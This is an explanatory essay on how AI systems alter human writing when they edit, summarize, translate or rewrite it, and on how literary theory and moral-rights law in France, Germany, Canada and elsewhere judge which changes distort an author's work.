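# Preserving authorial intent when AI systems edit, summarize, translate or rewrite human works

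## How AI systems alter human writing, and at whose request

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask chatbots to write new text, but also to clean up, shorten or translate existing writing. Such a change is called a transformation. The original human writing is the source text, and the person or company that asks for the change is the requester. A transformation is faithful to the degree that it keeps what the author meant, within the limits of the requested change.

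Many Americans use AI to revise, translate or summarize text, but polls differ on how many. In a January 2026 survey of 1,144 American adults, reported in Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, 44% had used AI at least once to revise something they had written, 37% to translate a text into English, and 34% to summarize a longer text or a book. Only 15% revised with AI at least weekly, though the figure was 23% among people with a bachelor's degree. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April, found lower figures: 30% for summaries, 26% for translation and 24% for drafting or proofreading. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the share of adults who have used AI for revision can only be estimated at between about a quarter and just under half. The upward trend is clearer. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans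 who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in the year to September 2026.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was the most common work-related use. About two-thirds of the work-related writing messages asked for changes to an existing text, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. David Deming, one of the study's economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that typical requests include critiquing an op-ed, cutting 1,000 words to 800, and translating a text into Farsi.

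It is harder to count how much of the output reaches the public. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. That figure doesn't separate pages that AI wrote from pages that it substantially edited, and it presumably excludes pages with only light edits.

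### Edit, summarize, translate, rewrite

Requests for a transformation mostly come down to four operations, and each gives the system a different licence. An invented source text of two sentences makes the differences visible:

> In our small survey, most of the nurses we asked said they slept worse after night shifts, which may be why so many quit. I wouldn't bet my house on it, but somebody ought to of looked sooner.

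The text contains one plain error ("ought to of"). It also contains hedges, words that limit a claim's strength or scope ("in our small survey", "may", and the remark about the house). It has a voice too, the habits of wording and rhythm by which readers recognize a writer.

Editing means repairing or improving a text without turning it into a different one. An editor may correct spelling, grammar and punctuation and, with a wider brief, clumsy wording, but should keep the claims, the order of the argument and the voice. A minimal edit might replace "of" with "have" and change nothing else. Researchers who build grammar-correction systems treat minimal editing as a separate task. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) distinguishes minimal-edit correction, which fixes errors and preserves the original phrasing, from fluency-oriented correction, which permits extensive changes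 of wording. Someone who types "edit this" into a chatbot hasn't specified which kind they want.

A summarizer may drop examples, asides and most of the voice, but should keep the main claims, their hedges and their relative weight. For example, a summary might read: "Most nurses in a small survey reported worse sleep after night shifts; the author thinks this may explain why many quit, and that someone should have looked into it sooner." This summary omits the house mentioned in the original, and few people would object.

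A translator may replace every word but is expected to keep nearly everything else, including tone. The second sentence might begin in French with *Je n'en mettrais pas ma main au feu*, literally "I would not put my hand in the fire for it". This doesn't mention a house, but it conveys the original's meaning and tone better than a word-for-word version would. Translation also forces choices the author never made. The English didn't specify the nurses' gender, but French uses *infirmières* for female nurses and *infirmiers* for men or a mixed group.

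Rewriting allows the most freedom. The rewriter may change wording, order, length, tone and even genre to suit a new purpose or audience, and what must be kept depends on the request. A version for a class of ten-year-olds might read, "We asked a small group of nurses about working at night. Most said they sleep worse afterwards. That might be why so many nurses leave their jobs, but we aren't sure. Someone should have checked this earlier."

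Any of the four requests could also produce this version: "Night shifts ruin nurses' sleep and drive them out of the profession, and hospital managers ignored it for years." It is fluent and on the subject, but it makes changes that none of the requests permits: it drops the survey and every hedge, and it accuses managers whom the source text never mentions.

### Why a small correction can change the whole text

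A human copyeditor assumes that the text stands, so she marks individual places and leaves the rest as the author typed it. Where she suspects the author meant something else, she writes a query in the margin and waits for an answer.

A language model usually works in another way. It takes in the instruction and the source text as one long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the string and computes again, until it picks a marker that ends the text. *Interactive Text Generation* (2023) gives the standard formula. The probability of a whole new draft *a*, given the situation *S*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

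p(*a* | *S*) = p(*a*₁ | *S*) × p(*a*₂ | *a*₁, *S*) × p(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂, *S*) × …

In this procedure, the model produces every sentence again, including those that come out unchanged. Any sentence can therefore change, even when the requester only wanted one comma fixed.

Models are good at reproducing text word for word, but small risks add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an independent 99.9% chance of reproducing each word exactly. The chance that it reproduces a 1,000-word text without changes is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Random slips are probably less of a concern than systematic changes. When a model assigns a higher probability to ordinary wording than to the author's odd wording, it is biased toward changing the text, and odd wording often carries the author's voice. For example, a model might change "I wouldn't bet my house on it" to "this is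 not conclusive".

OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs*, a page of technical documentation, describes a feature for developers who are "regenerating a text or code file with minor modifications". The developer sends the text that should mostly come back unchanged, and the answer arrives faster. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* presents the same feature as an alternative to having the model regenerate everything from scratch when a large text needs only minimal changes. The feature does not guarantee that any sentence will stay unchanged.

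*Interactive Text Generation* also describes a model that makes a series of edits to the old draft and determines after each one whether to stop, which is closer to what a copyeditor does. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (2022), an overview of such systems, reports that they are faster and less prone to hallucination, meaning invented content. Today's chatbots can work somewhat like this when the surrounding software lets them replace single passages in a file. That protects the passages they leave alone, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that such tools did not improve results in its test. Even the leading models of that spring corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing.

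Asking a model only to correct grammatical errors does not reliably limit it to those corrections. Models also rewrite well-formed passages by swapping synonyms and rephrasing clauses, which researchers call overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no further training, in which the same model corrects the text several times and a program keeps only the edits that enough of the versions share. "Ought to have" would presumably appear in nearly every version, and any particular synonym for "quit" in only a few.

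Software can compare the old text with the new one afterwards and display the differences as tracked changes. The author then gets a possibly very long list of alterations with no queries attached, and has to find the harmful changes in it.

### Who asks for the change

The same edit, summary, translation or rewrite can be convenient or outrageous, depending on who asked for it, whether the author agreed, who reads the result, and whose name is on it.

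Authors who make the request themselves consent by making it. They can read the result before anyone else does, and they publish it under their own name. This is ordinary practice by now. In a poll from August 2025, YouGov found that of the Americans who write with AI, 48% use it to revise particular sentences and 33% to revise entire documents. Josh Bernoff, who edits books for a living, puts the share of his current projects that are at least partly AI-assisted at around 90%, as Bernoff (2026), in *10 painful truths about your AI-assisted book manuscript*, tells prospective clients. (They are business-minded people who chose to hire him, so the figure is no estimate for books in general.)

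Agreeing to use a tool is not the same as agreeing to every word it supplies. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes finding AI-invented quotations in his published book. The manuscript had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 quotations were still faulty.

A publisher or other rights holder normally has the author's contractual agreement to some editing and sells the result under the author's name, but the author may not know that a machine took part. In October 2026 The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarized a *Wired* feature in which bestselling novelists complained anonymously of revisions that did not entirely make sense and of marketing copy with invented quotations from one writer's novel. Anonymous complaints cannot establish how widespread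 this is, and a Macmillan executive told *Wired* that the company's leadership had issued no directive to use Google's Gemini in any part of the publishing process. AI use in the trade is common, however. Publishers Weekly reported from a 2025 industry survey that nearly half of book professionals used AI tools for work.

The Authors Guild (2026), an American writers' organization, responded in April to reports that publishing staff were putting manuscripts into chatbots without permission. It asked publishers to obtain written consent first, and it drafted a contract clause that bars the publisher from editing a manuscript with AI, except with "basic spelling and grammar-checking applications". How much AI editing this exception allows depends on the software, since a grammar checker built on a language model may regenerate every sentence it checks.

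Sometimes the request to use AI comes from someone the author hired. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI text. David Hayes' *AI, Writing, and Publishing* (2026) records Ballard's statement that a person she had hired to edit the original self-published version used AI without her knowledge. There is no settled account of how the book was written, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). If Ballard is right, she never consented to the AI edits that damaged her reputation.

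Platforms, the companies that carry other people's work to an audience, often alter that work without asking the writer or the publisher, and the altered words appear in public next to the publisher's name. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* describes two cases from Google. In a test in its search results, Google took a headline in *The Verge* that teased Microsoft about how it was renaming Copilot, its AI assistant, and replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google called this a small experiment and had no plans to roll it out. In Discover, the news feed in its smartphone app, machine-written headlines have been official policy since January 2026. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", appeared above a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt,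 2026) reported that by June Google also appeared to be grouping several publishers' stories under a single AI summary.

Some platforms do ask for permission. Google runs a pilot program in which publishers agree to AI-powered overviews of their articles in Google News and Gemini, and it has also asked participants for broad rights over their content, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). Google counted 400 publications in the program by October (*400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, 2026). But the publication makes the agreement, and the reporter who wrote the article may have had no say in it.

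Readers also ask for transformations for their own use. They don't seek the author's consent or publish the result, and the author will probably never see it. Amazon's "Ask this Book" feature, for example, lets people ask an AI about the book they are reading, and Publishers Weekly reports a debate over whether such tools are lawful and reliable. Private summaries are mostly harmless compared with rewritten headlines, but the reader comes away believing that the author said what the summary said, and may repeat it. Hayes opened his account of the *Shy Girl* affair with a paragraph copied from Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer above the search results. The paragraph read well, but it attributed the cancellation to evidence that AI had helped create the book and left out Ballard's explanation.

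This raises two questions. The first is when a change distorts a work, given that every edit, summary, translation and rewrite changes it somehow. Courts and artists argued about that long before language models existed, partly in terms of moral rights, the personal rights that an author in many countries keeps even after selling the copyright. The second, an engineering question, is how to instruct a system not to distort a work and then test whether it complied.

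## What an author's intention is, and which part of it can be preserved

An author can intend several things with one sentence, and an edit can keep some of them while losing others. The critic Michael Hancher's 1972 essay "Three Kinds of Intention" distinguishes programmatic, active and final intention. Programmatic intention is the plan to make a certain kind of thing, such as a sonnet, a sermon or an apology. Active intention is what the author understands herself to be doing in the words, such as asserting, doubting or mocking. It covers both what she means and how she wants readers to take it. Final intention is what she hopes the text will bring about, such as making readers cry or getting them to buy her next book.

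An invented letter of resignation includes the sentence "I have learned a great deal here, mostly about patience." The writer planned a polite letter. She means that she learned something and that the place was exasperating, and she hopes her colleagues will laugh. If she asks a chatbot for a more professional version, it might produce "I have learned a great deal here, including the value of patience." That is still the polite letter she planned, but it no longer expresses her complaint, which was part of her meaning. "Working here has tried my patience" keeps the complaint but isn't polite. "I have learned a great deal here, although I should add that most of it concerned the subject of patience" keeps both the politeness and the complaint, but it won't make her colleagues laugh.

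Hancher's scheme soon reached scholarly editors, who establish the text of a literary work from manuscripts, proofs and printings that disagree. The reference page *Intentionalism* traces their intentionalist school to Fredson Bowers and names G. Thomas Tanselle as its best representative today. In "The Editorial Problem of Final Authorial Intention" (1976), Tanselle adopted Hancher's active intention as the one that matters to an editor. An editor who finds two different words in two printings asks which one the author meant to use there. Whether the author hoped to get rich is beside the point. (Unhelpfully, "final" in Tanselle's title means the author's latest wishes, while Hancher's "final intention" means the hoped-for result. "Intended effect" is a clearer name for the latter.)

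Meaning and effect are hard to separate. In the last chapter of Stephen Crane's manuscript of *The Red Badge of Courage*, two soldiers hear that a comrade has died. One swears, while the other, Henry, is busy remembering his own heroics and feels gleeful. Crane adds no comment, and the first published edition lacks the passage. A summarizer would probably drop it early because the plot doesn't need it, but readers would then lose a strong reason to judge Henry harshly. Effects like this occur as people read, and they are part of what the author is doing in the text. An editor can't preserve an author's hopes about sales or votes, because those outcomes depend on too many other people.

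Another editorial theorist, Peter Shillingsburg, sets a narrower limit. In passages collected in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's *intentionality*, he separates the intention to mean from the intention to do, which is the intention to record a specific sequence of words and punctuation. He confines editors to the intention to do, because intended meaning is "in any case irrecoverable with certainty". This works for editors who print the author's own words, and software can check it by comparing two files, but it doesn't work for translators, who replace every word. Any transformation that goes beyond correction requires a judgment about meaning, though that judgment doesn't have to be certain. Copyeditors routinely infer what authors meant, and they ask when they can't tell.

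### Whether intention fixes meaning

Many critics have denied that authors have any special say over what their works mean. If they are right, there may be no intended meaning to preserve.

"The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, makes the best-known case against using a poet's intention as a standard for judging the poem. Its main argument is a dilemma. If the poet succeeded in doing what he intended, the poem itself shows it, and the critic needn't look elsewhere. If he failed, the critic has to go outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it. Wimsatt and Beardsley also argued that a poem is made of public language and leaves its author's control at publication, so asking a living poet what a line alludes to wouldn't settle a critical question. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, says they also had a professional motive, because they wanted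 critics to have a monopoly on evaluation while academic English was establishing itself as a discipline. Even if they had that motive, it doesn't refute the dilemma.

A better reply is that words alone often don't show what someone is doing with them. An office worker who says "Mostly about patience" is joking, but a novice leaving a monastery could mean it sincerely. Wimsatt and Beardsley could answer that the speaker and the setting are part of the public evidence, and they did allow some biographical evidence about what words meant to a writer. But a critic who considers all this is using much the same evidence as someone trying to work out the author's intention.

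Their position replaces the duty to the author's meaning with a stricter duty to the words. In 1941, for example, the critic F. O. Matthiessen admired the phrase "soiled fish of the sea" in Herman Melville's *White-Jacket* for its startling adjective, but Melville had written "coiled" and a printer had supplied the "s". A reader who thinks intention is irrelevant may still prefer "soiled", but he can't credit it to Melville, and he should know whose words they are if he is going to interpret them closely.

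Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He argued that a text is a fabric of quotations from the surrounding culture, that language speaks in it rather than the author, and that assigning it an author closes off its meaning. The quotations come together, he wrote, in the reader. If he is right, a chatbot that rewrites a text is recombining quotations again, and there is no original meaning for it to betray and so no duty to preserve what the author meant.

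Even if Barthes is right about meaning, publishers still have a duty not to put a writer's name on words she neither chose nor agreed to. Her name on a text tells readers that she did one or the other, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what the words mean or who decides their meaning. People will also quote the words against her, and hire or sue her because of them. *Intentionalism and Texts with Too Many Authors*, an essay on works with several writers, helps to explain why a follower of Barthes can consistently accept this duty. It distinguishes the claim that a text means what its author intended from the claim that a connection to the author's intention determines which text it is. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second.

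In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), E. D. Hirsch defended the view that a text means what its author willed to convey by a particular series of signs, provided that those signs can convey it to others. He distinguished this meaning from significance, which is the relation between the meaning and something else, such as a later reader's situation. A 1920s essay on immigration still means what it meant when it came out, though its significance has changed a great deal. On this view, a rewriter still has a duty to preserve what the author meant, and may add an introduction on why the essay matters today but may not change the essay itself to support today's views. Hirsch later defended this duty on explicitly ethical grounds. He argued that using an author's words merely for one's own purposes resembles using a person that way, and that an interpreter needs a strong reason to disregard what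 the author intended.

Authors sometimes fail to say what they mean, which is a problem for the view that their actual intentions fix meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* divides this view into absolute, extreme and moderate versions. Moderate intentionalists usually hold that an intention settles the meaning only where the words can support that meaning. One of the encyclopedia's examples is whether the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real. Suppose that James meant to leave this open, and that the text does leave it open. A summary that begins "A disturbed governess imagines ghosts" would then be wrong both for Hirsch, who would cite James's intention, and for Wimsatt and Beardsley, who would cite the text.

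The philosopher Jerrold Levinson proposed a compromise called hypothetical intentionalism, in which a work means what a well-informed reader would most reasonably suppose the author intended, given the text, the author's earlier work and the public circumstances. Private evidence doesn't count, so even if the resigning employee's diary revealed that she was sincere about patience, the remark would still be a joke at the firm's expense. Critics object that readers would have to stand by a hypothesis after learning that it is false. Levinson answers that readers of literature want to know what the work means in its context, which can differ from what its author privately meant. But he holds that the author's actual intention decides what kind of work it is, so Hancher's programmatic intention still counts.

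Levinson's version also leaves a duty, and it is the one an AI system could most plausibly carry out, since a system works from texts and public facts and has no access to anyone's mind. But it needs enough of those texts and facts, and a model that receives one pasted paragraph has far less to go on than Levinson's reader. When the author is making the request, hypotheses about her intention should give way to her own account. If she says a suggested sentence isn't what she meant, nobody in this debate has an argument for overruling her about her own unfinished draft.

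### Authors who change their minds

Hancher dated an author's active intention to the moment the author finishes the text, but some authors finish without a single intention. Melville wrote the first half of *Pierre* with one purpose and most of the second half with a very different one, and never reconciled them. An editing system that reconciled them would be carrying out an intention Melville never had.

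Some writers revise a work for decades. *Intentionalism* notes that Tanselle allows for initial, medial and final intentions, although editors mostly pursue the final one. The Lexicon of Scholarly Editing quotes Hans Zeller, who argued that an intention that changes over time can be established only by speculation, and that we can hardly determine our own former intentions. It also quotes Kenneth Price, who doubted that a writer's last choices deserve priority, since a writer may be less daring at the end of life than before. John Bryant, also quoted there, treated the changes themselves as evidence, because a revision shows that the writer meant to alter the meaning.

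Tanselle's distinction between horizontal and vertical revisions transfers well to AI editing. Horizontal revisions refine a work within its existing conception, while vertical revisions try to turn it into a different sort of work. For horizontal revisions, the latest version is normally the best guide to what the author wanted. A vertical revision produces a second work, which an editor shouldn't blend with the first. This suggests that a chatbot should work from the version the author supplied, improve it as the kind of thing it already is, and ask before making it another kind of thing. Rewriting a wry complaint as a professional memo, for example, is a vertical revision even if the edits are small.

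### Raymond Carver and Gordon Lish

Raymond Carver's stories involve all of these difficulties, because he changed his mind, his editor reshaped the text, and his consent was questionable. In May 1980 Carver gave Gordon Lish, his editor at Knopf, permission to edit his new collection if that would make the stories better. Lish cut the manuscript in two rounds to less than half its length. On July 8, after reading the result, Carver wrote to Lish and begged him to stop production. He explained that friends had already seen the longer versions. He had been sober for only three years and feared that he might never write another story if the book came out in that form. Within days he was writing friendly letters again and asking for much smaller changes. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* appeared in 1981 largely as Lish had cut it, and it made Carver famous.

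Lish's cuts to Carver's "A Small, Good Thing" turned a story about consolation into one about menace, which is a clear case of vertical revision. In both versions, a car hits a boy on his birthday, and while he lies in a coma a baker keeps telephoning about the uncollected cake. In Carver's manuscript, the boy dies, the parents confront the baker, and he apologizes and feeds them warm bread. Lish removed roughly three-quarters of the text, retitled the story "The Bath", and ended it on a phone call, with the boy's fate unknown. Many of the sentences he left are Carver's.

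Carver let the book go out under his name, so he presumably consented in a legal sense. But his agreement is weak evidence of what he intended, because he depended on Lish and was afraid of what would happen if they broke. Price's remark in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing that final versions often reflect the concerns of editors and censors more heavily than earlier ones fits this case. An author's choices after such pressure has ended are better evidence. Carver published the long "A Small, Good Thing" in his next major collection, in 1983, and chose it again for his selected stories in 1988. But in the 1988 volume he kept Lish's versions of several other stories, including the title story of the 1981 book. He seems to have come to accept some of the cuts and not others.

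*Beginners*, published in 2009, more than twenty years after Carver's death, prints the collection as he submitted it in 1980. It is the book he intended that spring, though he was also inviting Lish to improve it. Some readers prefer Lish's shorter versions, and the spareness that critics praised as Carver's was partly Lish's work. If the 1981 stories in fact have two authors, a summary or translation should keep what both men contributed. The 1981 cover is misleading because it names only Carver. Publishing *Beginners* under its own title was a good solution, because readers can now choose either text and know which one they are reading.

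Consent to AI edits can be equally weak evidence of intention, for instance when an author clicks "accept all" on 600 changes an hour before a deadline.

### Rebuilding *The Magnificent Ambersons*

AI companies have also begun offering to undo old distortions of a work. Orson Welles's second film, *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1942), follows a rich Midwestern family into ruin. Welles had signed a revised contract that did not give him the right to the final cut, and he was filming in Brazil when a preview audience jeered the film. The studio, RKO, cut it from 131 minutes to 88, replaced its bleak ending with a cheerful one and later destroyed the missing footage. The composer, Bernard Herrmann, objected to having his name on the altered film and had it taken off the credits.

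In September 2025 Edward Saatchi's company Fable, which runs an AI platform called Showrunner, announced that it would recreate the lost 43 minutes. Saatchi speaks of "righting a historic wrong" in the fullest account, a February 2026 *New Yorker* article by Michael Schulman, which the fan page *Appreciation & the AI Reconstruction* reprints. Fable plans to film live actors speaking Welles's dialogue and then overlay the faces and voices of the 1942 cast.

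Fable can recover a good deal of what Shillingsburg called the "intention to do" this way. RKO's staff had written a cutting continuity, a document that lists each line, camera movement and shot length, and many photographs survive. Brian Rose, a filmmaker who had spent years on his own animated reconstruction, showed Schulman that he had to guess more where less evidence survived. RKO had deleted about half of a bathroom scene, but the camera positions repeat, so Rose could fill in the missing shots. For a wordless scene in which George, the family's heir, places a photograph on a mantelpiece, he had one still and a written description of the hand movements. For a scene in which Aunt Fanny turns a visitor away, he had a single close-up, so he drew a floor plan of the set and worked out the only room and camera angle that fitted the description.

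A performance can't be deduced this way. Welles thought the lost boarding-house scene was the best in the film. It runs for six minutes with barely two minutes of dialogue, so most of it is silence between two people who have nothing left to say to each other. The continuity records how long the silence lasts, but the actors' expressions have to come from another source. Without guidance, Saatchi's system tends to make characters look happier, especially women, and in one clip it gave the despairing Fanny a smirk. RKO's executives had deliberately made the same scene happier. Fable uses live actors to counter this tendency in its system, but then the acting is theirs. When Schulman stood in for Joseph Cotten and stumbled over a line, the resulting clip showed Cotten's face and voice with Schulman's delivery, including his laugh at the mistake.

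The result will be an informed guess at what Welles intended, something like Levinson's hypothesis in film form. But Levinson's reader guesses at the meaning of a finished work, whereas Fable has to guess at part of the work itself. The "original version" is also less fixed than the phrase implies. Welles thought the 131-minute cut was too long and cabled long lists of changes from Brazil. Twenty years later, he hoped to shoot a new ending with the surviving actors. The version Fable is rebuilding reflects what Tanselle calls a medial intention, and it is the best documented one.

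The reconstruction was still unfinished in August 2026, according to La Provincia di Como's *L’AI riporta in vita i classici del cinema* (2026). Open Culture's *The Lost Scenes of Orson Welles’ The Magnificent Ambersons* (2026) had called it unauthorized in May. Saatchi announced the project without the rights, which Warner Bros. largely holds, and without telling Welles's estate. He has since called not telling the estate a mistake. He plans to show the scenes in academic and archival settings from about 2027, with no commercial release, according to The Daily Star's *AI to resurrect Orson Welles’ lost masterpiece at Venice*. Beatrice Welles, the director's daughter, told Schulman that she was sceptical, because nobody and nothing can think like her father, but grateful for the team's respect. Anne Baxter's daughter was more critical of the use of her mother's likeness and called the result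 a creation of someone else's truth.

Ray Kelly, who runs the Welles fan site Wellesnet, doesn't expect the reconstruction to replace the 1942 release. He thinks enthusiasts could use it to get a sense of what Welles intended. That is a reasonable use, provided the new scenes are labeled to distinguish them from the ones Welles shot. The label is more necessary because Fable aims to blend the two seamlessly.

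## The right of integrity: legal tests for distortion

Orson Welles's contract did not give him the final cut of *The Magnificent Ambersons*, and American law gave him no other way to stop RKO from recutting it. In many countries today, an author in his position could go to court, because the right of integrity lets authors object to some changes even after they have sold the copyright. Judges there have had to decide which changes distort a work and what the author must prove.

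### Article 6bis of the Berne Convention

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, is the international basis for the right of integrity. It lets authors object when someone modifies their work, or takes another derogatory action in relation to it, in a way that would harm their honor or reputation. Member countries adopted the article in 1928, and a 1978 guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, explains it clause by clause.

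A modification can be a cut as well as an insertion. In WIPO's examples, a producer may not drop scenes from a play on his own authority, and a publisher may not remove chapters from a narrative. Adaptors have more freedom, because a novel can't be filmed without changes, but the author can still insist that they keep the plot, the main features of the characters and the basic message.

The words "other derogatory action", which a conference in Brussels added in 1948, cover treatment that leaves the work intact. For example, an advertiser might print a pacifist's poem word for word in a brochure for artillery. Caslon's *colorizations and circuses* reports a real example from Sweden, where an appeals court ruled in 2006 for two directors after a broadcaster interrupted their films with commercials. Viewers still saw the scenes, but in one case the break removed the dramatic effect of switching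 from one scene to the next.

The action has to concern the work itself, which excludes some retellings. In *Maltz v. Witterick* (2016), a Canadian Federal Court case, the makers of a documentary about a Polish woman who hid three Jewish families during the Second World War sued a novelist who had used facts from it. They objected, among other things, to a character who resembled a filmmaker's great-grandfather and fell off a roof after a night of drinking. The judge said that even if the novelist had distorted the story, the filmmakers had rights only in their telling of it. By the same reasoning, someone who misdescribes a book in entirely new words may not have modified it.

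The author must also point to harm, though the treaty's phrase "would be prejudicial" suggests that likely harm is enough. Reputation is what other people think of the author. Honor is harder to define, but it seems to include an author's standing as an honest person, which can be damaged even when sales and reviews stay good. WIPO calls the formula "very elastic". Its example is a stage version with a slightly pornographic twist, which might ruin a serious author or might suit the work to a later age. WIPO leaves the author to decide which.

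It is unclear when the harm requirement applies. *Contemporary Problems of Integrity Protection of Copyrighted Works* (Pogácsás, 2019) sets out two readings. Under the first, authors must always show harm. Under the second, they must show it only for the "other derogatory action" at the end of the list, so any distortion of the text is enough by itself. Hungarian judges follow the second reading, which favors authors, and Pogácsás finds support for it in the French version of the treaty, which prevails when the language versions differ. But she quotes the French adjective in the singular, *préjudiciable*. A reprint of the French text, UNJF's *Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques* (1971), has the plural *préjudiciables*, which more naturally covers the whole list. Hungary can keep its rule under either reading, because countries may give authors more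 than the minimum protection.

The Berne Convention leaves remedies to national law and is hard to enforce on its own. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property backs most of the convention with the threat of trade sanctions, but it excludes Article 6bis.

### The national tests

| Country | What the author must show | Whose view counts | Main limits and defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
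| France | A change to the work's wording or spirit | The author's, which the judge checks against the work | The freedom an adaptation needs; the later creator's free expression |
| Germany | An impairment that could endanger the author's legitimate interests in the work | The judge's, after weighing both sides' interests | Changes the author couldn't refuse in good faith |
| Japan | A change against the author's will | The author's | Unavoidable changes; custom; consent |
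| Canada | A change that harms honor or reputation | The author's, then that of the public or experts | Lack of outside evidence; waiver |
| United Kingdom | A treatment that harms honor or reputation | The judge's, on evidence | Translation; news reporting; waiver |
| India | A distortion that would harm honor or reputation (before 1994, any distortion) | The judge's | Agreed changes that don't turn the work into a different one |

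French law does not require proof of harm to reputation. A writer who sues must show that someone altered the letter or spirit of the work, and the writer's own view carries great weight because the writer is usually the best witness to its spirit. Heirs can bring a claim generations later. In the Huston v. Turner colorization case, French judges enforced the right even for an American director who had signed it away at home.

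A dispute over Francis Poulenc's opera *Dialogues des Carmélites*, whose text comes from a play by Georges Bernanos, tested how far the right of integrity extends. At the end of the opera, revolutionaries guillotine a convent's nuns one by one, and the timid Blanche, who had fled, returns to die last. Dmitri Tcherniakov's 2010 Munich production moved the story to the present. As The 1709 Blog describes it, Blanche pulls the nuns out of a shed full of explosives, then goes back in and dies alone when it blows up. Tcherniakov didn't change the dialogue or the score, and he kept the sound of the falling blade.

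The heirs of both men sued, and in October 2015 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled for them. *Production of the opera 'Les Dialogues des Carmélites' banned on television* (Blocman, 2016) reports the judgment as a ban on the filmed version. The judges reasoned that the last scene gives all the earlier dialogue its meaning, so reversing it changes the meaning of the whole. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the ruling in June 2017. It reasoned that the words and music were unchanged and that the ending, as staged and "described by" Tcherniakov, respected the authors' themes of hope, martyrdom and grace. *Le dialogue des carmélites selon D. Tcherniakov*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, calls this a strictly objective test, which is slightly odd because the court relied partly on the director's own account of his ending.

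Whether a staging distorts a work depends largely on how abstractly a judge describes the work. Tcherniakov kept the opera's themes of martyrdom and grace, but in his version all but one of the sixteen or so women who go to their deaths together in the original survive. The court gave no rule for deciding whether the themes or the events define the work, and the same difficulty would arise for any summary that keeps a book's themes but loses its events.

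In its 2017 judgment, the Cour de cassation also faulted the appeals court for banning the recording without explaining why a fair balance with the director's creative freedom required it. This followed a May 2015 ruling (extract in the Revue générale du droit) that a court must explain such a balance in concrete terms. The Versailles Court of Appeal then decided for the production in November 2018, according to Eurojuris Magazine's *Renewed Success For Artistic Freedom*. The article relies on the Munich opera's own lawyer, who plays down the change, but the outcome is certain. The Cour de cassation had also leaned towards creative freedom in 2007, when it held that sequels to *Les Misérables* do not violate Victor Hugo's moral right merely by being sequels.

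German law makes balancing interests part of the test. Under section 14 of the Copyright Act, a judge asks whether someone has impaired the work, whether this could endanger the author's legitimate intellectual or personal interests in it, and whether those interests outweigh the other side's. A licensee may make changes that the author couldn't refuse in good faith, such as correcting a misprint. The outcome can be hard to predict, which encourages settlements. In 2015 Bertolt Brecht's publisher objected to a Munich production of his play *Baal* because the director, Frank Castorf, had inserted a lot of text by other writers. The dispute was largely about the theater's license, and the two sides settled by allowing one more performance in Munich and one in Berlin.

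#### Canada and the United Kingdom

Under Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), a change infringes the right of integrity only if it prejudices the author's honor or reputation. The law presumes prejudice when someone alters a painting, sculpture or engraving, but writers have to prove it. They need both their own testimony that they feel injured and what the Federal Court, quoting an earlier case, calls "an objective evaluation of the prejudice based on public or expert opinion".

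The sculptor Michael Snow objected when a Toronto shopping mall tied Christmas ribbons around the necks of his sculpted geese. Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases* recounts that other recognized artists shared his concern and that the judge found it reasonable.

In 1992 the publisher Guérin put a long extract from Doric Germain's novel *La vengeance de l'orignal* into a school anthology, leaving out subplots and context and printing passages out of order. Germain had assigned his copyright to his own publisher, Prise de parole, but in Canada assigning copyright doesn't transfer moral rights. In *Prise de parole v. Guérin* (1995), the judge accepted that Guérin had substantially modified the novel without Germain's knowledge and that Germain was shocked and distressed. The integrity claim still failed because Germain had only his own evidence. Neither colleagues nor newspapers had ridiculed him,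 and he had heard no complaints. The court awarded Prise de parole $10,000 because of how Guérin had behaved. An appeal failed in 1996.

That reasoning is hard on writers. The court had said that an author needn't prove actual damage, yet it counted the absence of ridicule against Germain. Pupils who read a scrambled story in a schoolbook don't write to the author. They conclude that he tells stories badly, so the readers most likely to be misled by a bad abridgment are the least likely to supply evidence of it. Germain might have done better with an expert, such as a teacher or critic, who could testify to what the new order did to the novel. In *Maltz* the lack of any public or expert opinion was enough to defeat the moral rights claim.

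A physical defect in a copy of a book doesn't infringe the author's right of integrity. The fantasy novelist Anne Robillard objected when her publisher sold damaged copies of her books to a discount chain, but a court found no infringement, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Defeat of the Knight*.

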